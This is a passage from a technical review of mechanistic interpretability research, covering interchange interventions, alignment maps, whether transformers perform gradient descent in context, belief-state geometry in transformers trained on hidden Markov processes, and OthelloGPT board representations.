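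This is exactly the predicted output, so the swap succeeds completely. But the direction combines h₁, which has no influence on the output, with h₂, which carries no information. The intervention used the information in h₁ to switch on h₂, which opened a path to the output that the network does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues argue that something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. The model must complete a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in the model's middle layers signal which of the two name positions to ignore. Makelov and colleagues used an automated search to find directions that carry this signal, one in the residual stream, which passes information from layer to layer, and one in the hidden units of the eighth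 layer's feed-forward block, which the earlier work had found to contribute little.

| What they swapped | Shift towards the wrong name | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the block | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
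| The same direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

The shift is measured in log-odds, and 100% means that the model has no preference between the names on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next set of weights cancels out. A feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Swapping the whole block did not move the model toward the other name, but swapping one direction within it produced a shift of almost 50%. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part.

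Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, reject this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object to the word "illusion" because the effect is a genuine fact about the network's geometry. They also argue that the check can reject correct answers. In the three-unit network, they apply it to h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal. After they remove the disconnected part, copying 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect.

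That figure depends on how the swap is calculated. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues swap with the shortened version. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping the network's whole position along the remaining line, which gives the full output of 5 but also gives 5 for the misleading direction. Because this network has one output, only one line matters, so the check cannot distinguish the right direction from the wrong one under either calculation. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs, so the check may be more informative there.

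Wu and colleagues' practical criticisms are stronger. GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these sentences right, so flipping 4% of predictions looks to them like a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a shift of about 50%, even though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that reliably supplies half of the shift matters. Makelov and colleagues' other experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction may simply return the other fact's answer, and a fair test needs many training pairs and separate test pairs.

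The two groups mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about how much a successful swap establishes. It shows that a researcher can control the output from the place of the swap, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model. But the network may not normally send the signal through that place, and the failure of the whole-block swap suggests that it doesn't in the case of the feed-forward block.

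### Maps that do the computing

A direction is a simple, linear way to match activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when the alignment map, the function that matches a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, can be arbitrarily complex. The map converts each layer's activations into a list of numbers of the same length and assigns parts of the list to the variables. To intervene, the researcher swaps one part and runs the map backwards to get new activations, and the network continues from those.

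Their theorem says that some such map will make any algorithm for a task pass every interchange test on any network, if five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
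5. The network solves the task.

The network that adds y and z before x illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a researcher wants to show that it adds x and y first. By the second condition, the whole input can be recovered from the activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute x + y itself and put the result in the place reserved for it. When the researcher changes this value to 9 while z is 3, the algorithm outputs 12. By the third condition, some activations make the network output 12, and the map can convert the altered list into those activations. The map therefore does the addition, using the network only to supply the input and produce the output.

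The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random weights. This is also a good reason to expect that a probe can read sentiment from a random BERT. The fifth condition looks more restrictive, but the result did not seem to need it in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on the same name-completion task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one hidden variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

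The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy both before and after that point, so its score was no evidence of what the model had learned. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

The same thing happened in a small network that judged whether the inputs were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps fitted the expected algorithm well in the early layers and poorly in the third, a difference that would usually count as evidence about where the network represents the variables. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared, and even an untrained network exceeded 80%.

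### What each remedy assumes

Researchers can rule out elaborate maps by allowing only linear ones. This works if the network stores the variable linearly, but there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, and a linear search may miss those. A linear search also cannot test the assumption that storage is linear. Sutter and colleagues think that the close match between linear maps and the model's learning favours linear storage, but say that they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The misleading direction in the three-unit network was already linear, and the many explanations of XOR involved no elaborate maps, so a linear restriction would not have prevented either problem.

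Testing a map on new inputs can reveal that it has memorised its training examples, but only if the new inputs differ enough that memorised answers fail on them. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. In their main experiments, the maps generalised to unseen examples, including in random networks, because those examples were similar to the training examples. A map that had learned the general rule, and computed the variable from the input preserved in the network, could still pass the test.

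A comparison with null systems addresses that case, since such a map would do equally well on a random network. If trained and random networks both score 100%, the score is no evidence for the algorithm. Researchers could also use the comparison to choose a map, preferring one that succeeds on the trained network and fails on random ones. That is more principled than choosing linear maps by convention, but it assumes that the null system lacks the mechanism and resembles the trained network in every other relevant way. The comparison also does not rule out redundant pathways or rival algorithms, because a trained network can score higher than every random one and still fit two explanations.

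For those, researchers need interventions on which the explanations disagree, and they have to think of the explanations first. Méloux and colleagues suggest another requirement, taken from causal abstraction, that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In the two-unit network, this would rule out the explanation that mentions only A. However, it makes explanations of large networks much longer.

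The last option is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions, and few physicists worry about which is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view of networks. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers certain questions, and recommends that researchers state those questions, report how well the model answers them, and list the other models that do equally well. This assumes that someone can say in advance what the explanation is for. The standard is sensible for predicting or steering a network, provided that researchers still compare the result with null systems, because an explanation that seems useful may fit those systems equally well. However, if two algorithms with different hidden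 variables pass every available test, the evidence supports only the claim that the network behaves like each of them under those tests, not that it implements one rather than the other.

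## Gradient descent inside transformers that learn from examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, after reading three film reviews with their ratings, it may rate a fourth correctly. The network's weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so any learning must take place in its activations. The question is which learning algorithm the activations carry out.

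Most research on this question uses linear regression, which several textbook algorithms solve exactly. In the task from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt has a hidden rule, y = w·x, where w is a list of 20 random coefficients. The prompt gives pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, then a final input, x_q, whose output the network must predict. The coefficients are new in every prompt, so the network cannot memorise them.

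Gradient descent starts from a guess at the coefficients w and repeatedly moves them a small way in the direction that most reduces the error. Its natural hidden variable is the current estimate of w. Engineers use gradient descent to train networks, and in 2022 two groups argued that a trained transformer may also run it internally, on the examples in its prompt.

### One layer of attention as one gradient step

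Take the squared error ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which equals −Σyᵢxᵢ when w is zero. One step of size η from zero therefore gives w₁ = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

w₁·x_q = (ηΣyᵢxᵢ)·x_q = ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x_q).

The right-hand side has the form of an attention layer. Attention multiplies a "query" vector from the current position by a "key" vector from each position, then adds up "value" vectors weighted by the results. Standard attention applies a softmax to the results before using them as weights, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Linear attention skips the softmax. If the keys are xᵢ, the query is x_q and the values are yᵢ scaled by η, linear attention outputs exactly the prediction of one gradient step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that do this and shows that a stack of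 K such layers can perform K steps.

This construction proves that some weights make the architecture perform the gradient descent step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that this doesn't show whether training finds those weights. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the one-step construction but warns against using it to explain observed in-context learning.

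The algebra also shows that an attention layer can make the same prediction as gradient descent without computing w, which is a problem for anyone who looks for w in the activations. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent computes the coefficient w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 and multiplies it by 3. The attention layer multiplies the query by each input, getting 3 and 6, and then computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The outputs are identical but the hidden variables differ, as with the network that adds y and z first.

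With linear attention, some of the agreement also follows from the architecture. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that, in its setup, every L-layer linear transformer with one attention head per layer gives the same output as L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix multiplies each gradient before the step. A match with some version of preconditioned gradient descent is therefore no evidence about what such a network learned, and a study would need to identify the matrix to find that out.

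### Rival algorithms that agree

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ, times the squared size of the coefficients. It has no steps. With one input variable, its coefficient is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ (Σxᵢ² + λ).

With λ = 0, this becomes ordinary least squares, which is optimal when the outputs contain no noise. The table compares all three methods for the query x = 3.

| Examples | One gradient step, η = 0.1 | Ridge, λ = 5 | Least squares |
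|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| (10, 20), (20, 40) | 300 | 5.94 | 6 |

In the first row, a network that predicts 3 could be using either of the first two methods. The gradient coefficient is ηΣxᵢyᵢ, so the two methods agree whenever Σxᵢ² = 1/η − λ, which here is 5. Varying the outputs or the query cannot separate the methods, because neither appears in this condition. A researcher would need to change the number or size of the inputs.

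Training prompts often contain inputs of similar size, so Σxᵢ² varies little for a given number of examples. Larger inputs are a better test, but only agreement between the network and the algorithm is easy to interpret. A network that disagrees with the algorithm on larger inputs may still run it on inputs like those in training, because networks often fail outside their training range for other reasons.

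### The evidence from 2022

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with standard attention on problems with eight coefficients and compared the transformers' predictions with those of several textbook methods. A 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the smallest set, which least squares conventionally selects. When the outputs contained noise, the network's predictions followed those of ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

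Smaller networks matched different algorithms. One gradient step best matched a one-layer network, though not well. Ridge regression best matched networks with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more.

Least squares gives the best possible predictions in the noiseless task, so any well-trained network will approach those predictions, whatever its internal steps. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used probes to look for intermediate quantities. In a problem with four coefficients, they could decode Σyᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12. Probes did significantly worse on networks trained with one fixed set of coefficients, which could make predictions without learning from the prompt, so the probes were not computing these quantities entirely by themselves. But gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all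 use Σyᵢxᵢ, so finding it does not distinguish between them. Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary, and they did not intervene on the decoded quantities.

Von Oswald and colleagues had more direct evidence, from a single layer of linear attention trained on prompts with ten examples. After they corrected for a difference in scale that does not affect the output, the trained weights matched the weights they had constructed to perform a step of gradient descent. A network with the average of the trained and constructed weights performed just as well. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with each update damped, the error fell as it does under repeated gradient steps.

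They also tested inputs larger than those in training, and the network's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent. This is informative because, as the last row of the table shows, a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots wildly on large ones, whereas ridge regression stays close to the right answer. Other shared failures are less informative. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) shows that an attacker can control a one-layer linear transformer's prediction by changing a single example. Least squares and other methods whose predictions are linear in the outputs have a similar weakness, so this vulnerability does not distinguish between them.

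Together, the weights and the unfamiliar inputs are strong evidence that the trained layer computes the formula for one plain gradient step.

### Faster than gradient descent

Networks with more layers predicted better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking them most in the directions in which they vary most. To match a five-layer network, they had to tune two numbers for each layer. The fit was then almost perfect, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked reliably.

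Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers use a different kind of method. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. One of them, Iterative Newton, gradually improves an estimate, M, of the inverse of S = XᵀX, where the rows of X are the inputs:

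M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

w_k = M_k Xᵀy.

In the two-point example, S is 5, Xᵀy is 10 and the best prediction is 6. If M starts at 0.1, both methods start from a prediction of 3.

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 5.9999 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Newton's method squares the fraction of the initial error that remains. With this starting point, k Newton updates give exactly the same prediction as a total of 2ᵏ gradient steps. The methods can therefore be distinguished by how quickly their predictions improve, but not by a single prediction.

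Fu and colleagues measured this pace in a 12-layer transformer with standard attention, trained on problems with 20 coefficients. They fitted a new linear readout to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient descent steps, produced errors most similar to that layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

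The next experiment used inputs with 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent is slow on such inputs because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier inputs.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that each layer performs one plain gradient step, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. BFGS, which also approximates the curvature, matched the layers' progress too, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. With 12 layers, that construction could run only four iterations, whereas the trained network matched 21, so even if the network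 uses something like Newton's method, it does not use this construction.

The disagreement was partly about names. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++, with suitable settings, is itself a second-order method and converges at a rate typical of Newton's method. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues found the same rule in the weights of trained networks. They trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. One attention head per layer was enough, and three numbers per layer described almost everything in the main weight matrices. The resulting rule reproduced the activations after every layer with a mean squared error below 0.0006.

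This is better evidence than matching outputs, because it specifies the network's internal states and explains how the weights produce them. But Lutz and colleagues reject the name "gradient descent" for the rule. The network never receives or stores coefficients, and its repeated transformation of the inputs resembles Newton's method. Their result also applies only to linear attention. In these studies, no one has derived a comparable rule from the weights of a standard transformer.

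### Changing the estimate

None of these experiments replaced the coefficients that a network supposedly holds between layers and checked what happened next. Suppose the estimate in the two-point example is 1.5 and a researcher changes it to 3. Gradient descent's next estimate would be 3 − 0.1 × (5 × 3 − 10) = 2.5. The change wouldn't affect iterative Newton's next estimate, because iterative Newton recalculates w from M each time. The rule that Lutz and colleagues found contains no w to replace, so the researcher would have to alter the transformed inputs.

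Finding the estimate and replacing it with a new value is hard in practice, especially since Akyürek and colleagues' most accurate probes were nonlinear. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) suggests an easier target. It studies transformers that work through intermediate steps and write out the coefficients, instead of giving only a prediction. Researchers could overwrite a written estimate and compare the next one with the estimate each algorithm would produce.

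*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) supports the view that good predictions don't show which algorithm a network uses. It examines a linear attention layer that runs several times before producing an output. Training the layer with more repetitions pushed it towards a general gradient-descent solver and improved its results on unfamiliar problems, even though fewer repetitions already gave zero error on familiar ones. A network can therefore solve its training task perfectly without using a general form of gradient descent.

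*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares answer directly, and describes the evidence that training produces gradient descent as "still unclear". The construction does not settle what training produces either, because one of the study's trained networks may have skipped a division that the construction requires. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gradient descent needed four steps and a well-chosen step size to match a small trained network. That network seems too small to carry out four steps using the known construction, although a more compact construction might exist.

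Whether a toy model implements gradient descent depends on its architecture. There is good evidence that one trained layer of linear attention computes a gradient step, and that deeper linear networks can learn the GD++ rule. Standard transformers improve as fast as a second-order method, but their exact algorithm is still unknown.

### Language models

The networks above were trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models are trained to predict text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that earlier work conflated the claim that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent on a given task with the claim that ordinary training on text produces a model that does so. Constructions and regression experiments support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second.

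Shen and colleagues' main argument concerns the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when they put the same eight examples in ten different orders, the language model LLaMA-7B gave noticeably different predictions. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set. Versions of gradient descent that process examples separately can depend on order, but the two they tried were less sensitive to it than in-context learning.

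Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the examples, updating either all its weights or one set of matrices in a single layer. The fine-tuned and prompted models ranked different words as most likely. This comparison is less decisive, because they trained for 200 passes through the examples, far more than the few steps that a model might simulate while reading a prompt. They also acknowledge that they could not test every part of the model that might act as an internal learner.

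Another of their objections is weak. They point out that LLaMA's key and query matrices are much denser than those in von Oswald's construction, which are more than 99.99% zeros. But only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

Dai and colleagues argued that language models implicitly fine-tune themselves as they read examples. Their evidence was that prompting and real fine-tuning shifted the attention layers' outputs in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by comparing trained and untrained models. It showed that two unrelated random shifts could score 0.25 on the original similarity measure. On a corrected measure, where 1 means the same direction, a trained model with 1.3 billion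 parameters averaged about 0.09 over five tasks. An untrained model with random weights also averaged about 0.09, so the score is no evidence that training produced gradient descent. The trained model did score higher on a measure based on attention patterns, at about 0.22 compared with 0.15.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that in fine-tuning, the update to each layer depends on gradients from later layers, whereas when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier ones. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction resembled in-context learning more closely, but its score on the corrected measure still averaged only 0.17 over six tasks.

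*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops a theory of how to rewrite a prompt's effect as a change in weights and make that change permanent. Such a rewriting does not help to identify the algorithm, because some rewriting is always possible for a single input. If a prompt adds d to a layer's output for an input x, adding the matrix dxᵀ/|x|² to the layer's weights has the same effect on x, whatever process produced d. Evidence for gradient descent would have to show that the weight change follows the gradient of some error on the examples.

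*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compared reading with real gradient steps by updating the weights of several current models while they processed a document. The updates reduced the prediction error of models with softmax attention by 5 to 20%, and these models did better than the same models given the whole text without updates. If reading the text had already had the same effect as those updates, they should have added little. Models that combine softmax and linear attention gained less than 1%, which the study attributes to their internal state already adapting to the text. That fits the algebra linking linear attention to gradient steps, but a small gain does not show which algorithm adapted the state.

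The evidence therefore counts against the claim that language models in general learn from prompts by fine-tuning themselves. Some layers may still perform gradient-like updates on some tasks. To test this, researchers would first have to specify which internal quantities the model updates and which error the updates reduce. For most language tasks, they don't yet know either.

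## Bayesian belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

Hidden Markov processes provide a family of artificial prediction tasks for which the quantity a good predictor needs is known mathematically. Each process has a state that the observer never sees. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then randomly stays in that state or moves to another. To predict the next symbol, an observer has to estimate the state from the symbols so far. The best estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each state, called the belief state or belief. The Bayesian filter is the algorithm that updates this list as symbols arrive, and the belief is its hidden variable.

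### One step of the filter

Suppose that a process has two states. It emits the symbol A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and otherwise emits B. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who thinks the two states equally likely sees an A. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of state 1 becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

The process may then change state, so the belief about its new state is

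0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68.

The observer now expects another A with probability 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or 0.64.

For any number of states, let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The filter changes the belief b to

b′ = bT(x) ÷ (sum of the entries of bT(x)).

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new symbol, so the filter can forget all earlier symbols.

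### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in a small transformer they had trained to predict the next symbol of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle into a smaller region, and the next symbol does the same to that region. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

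The researchers recorded the 64 activations in the final layer for every possible input sequence, then used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from them. The predicted points closely reproduced the fractal. In one regression, they left out 80% of the inputs, and the fit held on those too. The error fell as the transformer trained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

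A second process tested whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. The process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who knows that a new group of three is about to start and one who has just seen its first digit both consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But once that next digit arrives, only the second observer can work out the one after it. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between their counterparts in the network, while next-symbol probabilities explained 31%. This fit required the activations of all layers together, because no single layer held the whole pattern.

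### What any good predictor must carry

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network performs Bayesian updating. The belief contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so an accurate predictor must obtain the relevant information whether it uses Bayesian updating, weighs each symbol separately or has memorised the answers. The correlation is strong evidence that the information is present, but it is about as likely under an equally accurate alternative as under Bayesian updating.

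A transformer can look back at the whole sequence, so the requirement is looser than for a network that must carry everything forward in one state. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear fit was therefore a discovery about trained networks, but it did not show what procedure they use.

Mess3 is an especially weak test, because a linear formula converts its next-symbol probabilities back into the belief. The belief can therefore be calculated from the output of any network that predicts the right probabilities. The same is true of the two-state process, where the probability of an A is 0.3 + 0.5b and b is the belief in state 1. If that probability is 0.64, b is 0.68.

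Even an untrained network can pass the decoding test. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four states and six symbols, and compared them with untrained copies and with a plain record of the last four symbols. The table gives the error of the decoded beliefs as Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

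| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Moderately | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Weakly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The record of four symbols does well because old evidence soon matters little. In the two-state example, one observer might start out certain of state 1 and another certain of state 2. After seeing four As, they assign state 1 probabilities of 0.85 and 0.69, respectively. The untrained transformer does well because, like the random BERT, it preserves much of its input.

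### Adding up evidence in parallel

The filter computes each belief from the previous one. A transformer processes all positions at once, so a layer cannot use its own result from the position before. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what an attention layer could do instead, then looked for it in transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Their formula is

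constrained belief = starting belief + sum over symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief).

The starting belief is the one an observer would hold before seeing any symbols. Each symbol's correction to it shrinks over time, because the state has had more time to change. In the two-state example, an A adds 0.18 to the belief about the next state, and its contribution falls by a fifth with every further step. Attention can sum these corrections in parallel, since it adds up weighted vectors from all earlier positions.

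| Symbols seen | Bayesian filter | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| AA | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| AAA | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| AAAA | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The sum is inaccurate because it counts each A in full, even when earlier As have already made state 1 likely. After four As, the sum is no longer a valid probability.

Piotrowski and colleagues found evidence of this sum in a one-layer network. Directly after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs rather than the true ones. The feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the true belief geometry. The attention weights also fell with distance at the predicted rate and depended little on the symbols.

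The theory also makes a less obvious prediction, that a single attention head should fail when the process is less likely to stay in its state than to move to any particular other state. In that case a symbol's correction should change sign at every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse and formed an incomplete geometry, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution. The formula fits less well when symbols are more informative, and the feed-forward step is not fully explained. Still, this rival account predicts the intermediate shape, the attention weights and the number of heads, which is much stronger support than a decoded belief alone could give.

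A one-layer network can represent the filter's beliefs, but it cannot implement the filter, which computes each belief from the previous one. Suppose a researcher changes the network's final belief after the first A from 0.68 to 0.2, and another A follows. The filter's next belief would be 0.42 instead of 0.78. The network would still arrive at 0.78, because no later attention layer can carry the edited belief to the next position.

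### Editing the belief

Deeper networks could pass some beliefs forward, so the architecture alone does not show what they do. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on the four-layer network from the 2024 study. An ordinary regression decoded the network's beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions the regression found barely affected the output.

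This happens because ordinary regression weights each independent direction by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance, whereas ridge regression first adds its penalty to the variance. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe gives far more weight to the direction in which the network hardly varies. A penalty of 0.01 changes the weights to about 0.5 and 0.1. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

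Emneby and colleagues fitted probes with a range of penalties and kept the one that made interventions most accurate. This probe decoded beliefs with about 42 times the error, but its edits produced output with about 110 times less error. A researcher who selected the probe by decoding accuracy could have wrongly concluded that the network ignores the belief. However, the edits were made at the final normalisation step, just before the output, so they tested how the network turns a belief into a prediction, not how it computes the belief. With Mess3, the edits also could not separate the belief from the next-symbol probabilities.

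Networks can also represent several beliefs separately. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two processes that influence each other, and found the belief about each in its own set of directions. When they replaced one belief with the belief from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new combination. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. This is good evidence that the network uses each belief as expected from the theory when it predicts the next symbols, although the same method failed to steer networks trained on some other processes.

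### Beliefs in language models

A language model that reads a long sequence from an unfamiliar process has to infer both the process and its current state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear probes explained 83 to 99% of the variation in the belief states at the best layer.

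The study also tested whether the activations match the beliefs only because they encode next-symbol probabilities, an explanation that Mess3 cannot exclude. In two of the other three families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities or their logarithms could. Replacing the belief at the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions towards those for the new belief, while inserting random beliefs did not produce the target predictions. But a belief includes information about the next symbol, which may account for the shift. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs without changing the next-symbol probabilities, and could decode the change in later layers. It remains unresolved whether the information in a belief beyond those probabilities affects later predictions.

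Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared rival algorithms directly in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. One was a spectral method, which estimates the process from short runs of symbols and then updates a belief step by step. Another was a linear n-gram method, which adds up a learned contribution from each of the last few symbols. They calculated each algorithm's internal values and inserted them into the model Qwen-3-1.7B. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were ambiguous, so that a long memory was useful, the n-gram values steered the predictions better than the spectral ones. The models' predictions also matched the n-gram method's much sooner than the spectral method's.

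Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the belief from a limited window of recent symbols instead of filtering step by step. One reason for caution is that their n-gram value is a set of scores for the next symbol, so it is closer to the output than a belief about the state. This closeness cannot fully explain their result, because predictions based on only the latest symbol are equally close to the output and had almost no effect in the same test. Balcells and colleagues' results are compatible with a window, since their main model typically predicted about as accurately as a method that uses only the last three to five symbols.

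The interventions also showed that a model did not always use a belief that could be decoded from its activations. In the first layers of Qwen, a probe decoded the belief well when memory mattered, but replacing the entire activation at that position did not steer the prediction. The belief was also easy to decode in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, and the same replacement did not steer its prediction either.

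### The Othello board and the idea of a world model

In the board game Othello, the moves so far determine the board, so an ideal observer is always certain of the position. In 2022 researchers trained a transformer on sequences of random legal moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. The network chose legal moves over 99% of the time, and nonlinear probes could decode the board. Linear probes trained to label pieces as black or white got more than 20% of squares wrong, but those trained to label them as "mine" or "yours" got under 1% wrong from the middle layers onward. Editing the decoded board changed the network's moves to suit the edited position.

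The network therefore uses its representation of the board, but researchers dispute whether one coherent algorithm produces that representation. One neuron follows the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule applies only to those squares and sometimes makes mistakes, which later layers correct. Such neurons suggest that the network relies on many local rules instead. Singh and colleagues found that short decision trees accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer. Removing the neurons for one pattern reduced the probability of a move by 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did.

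However, most of the neurons that fit such rules are in the layers that compute legal moves from the board. The earlier layers, which construct the board, are harder to describe this way, and other researchers have found circuits there that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following local rules. The evidence for a collection of rules is therefore stronger for how the network computes legal moves than for how it constructs the board.

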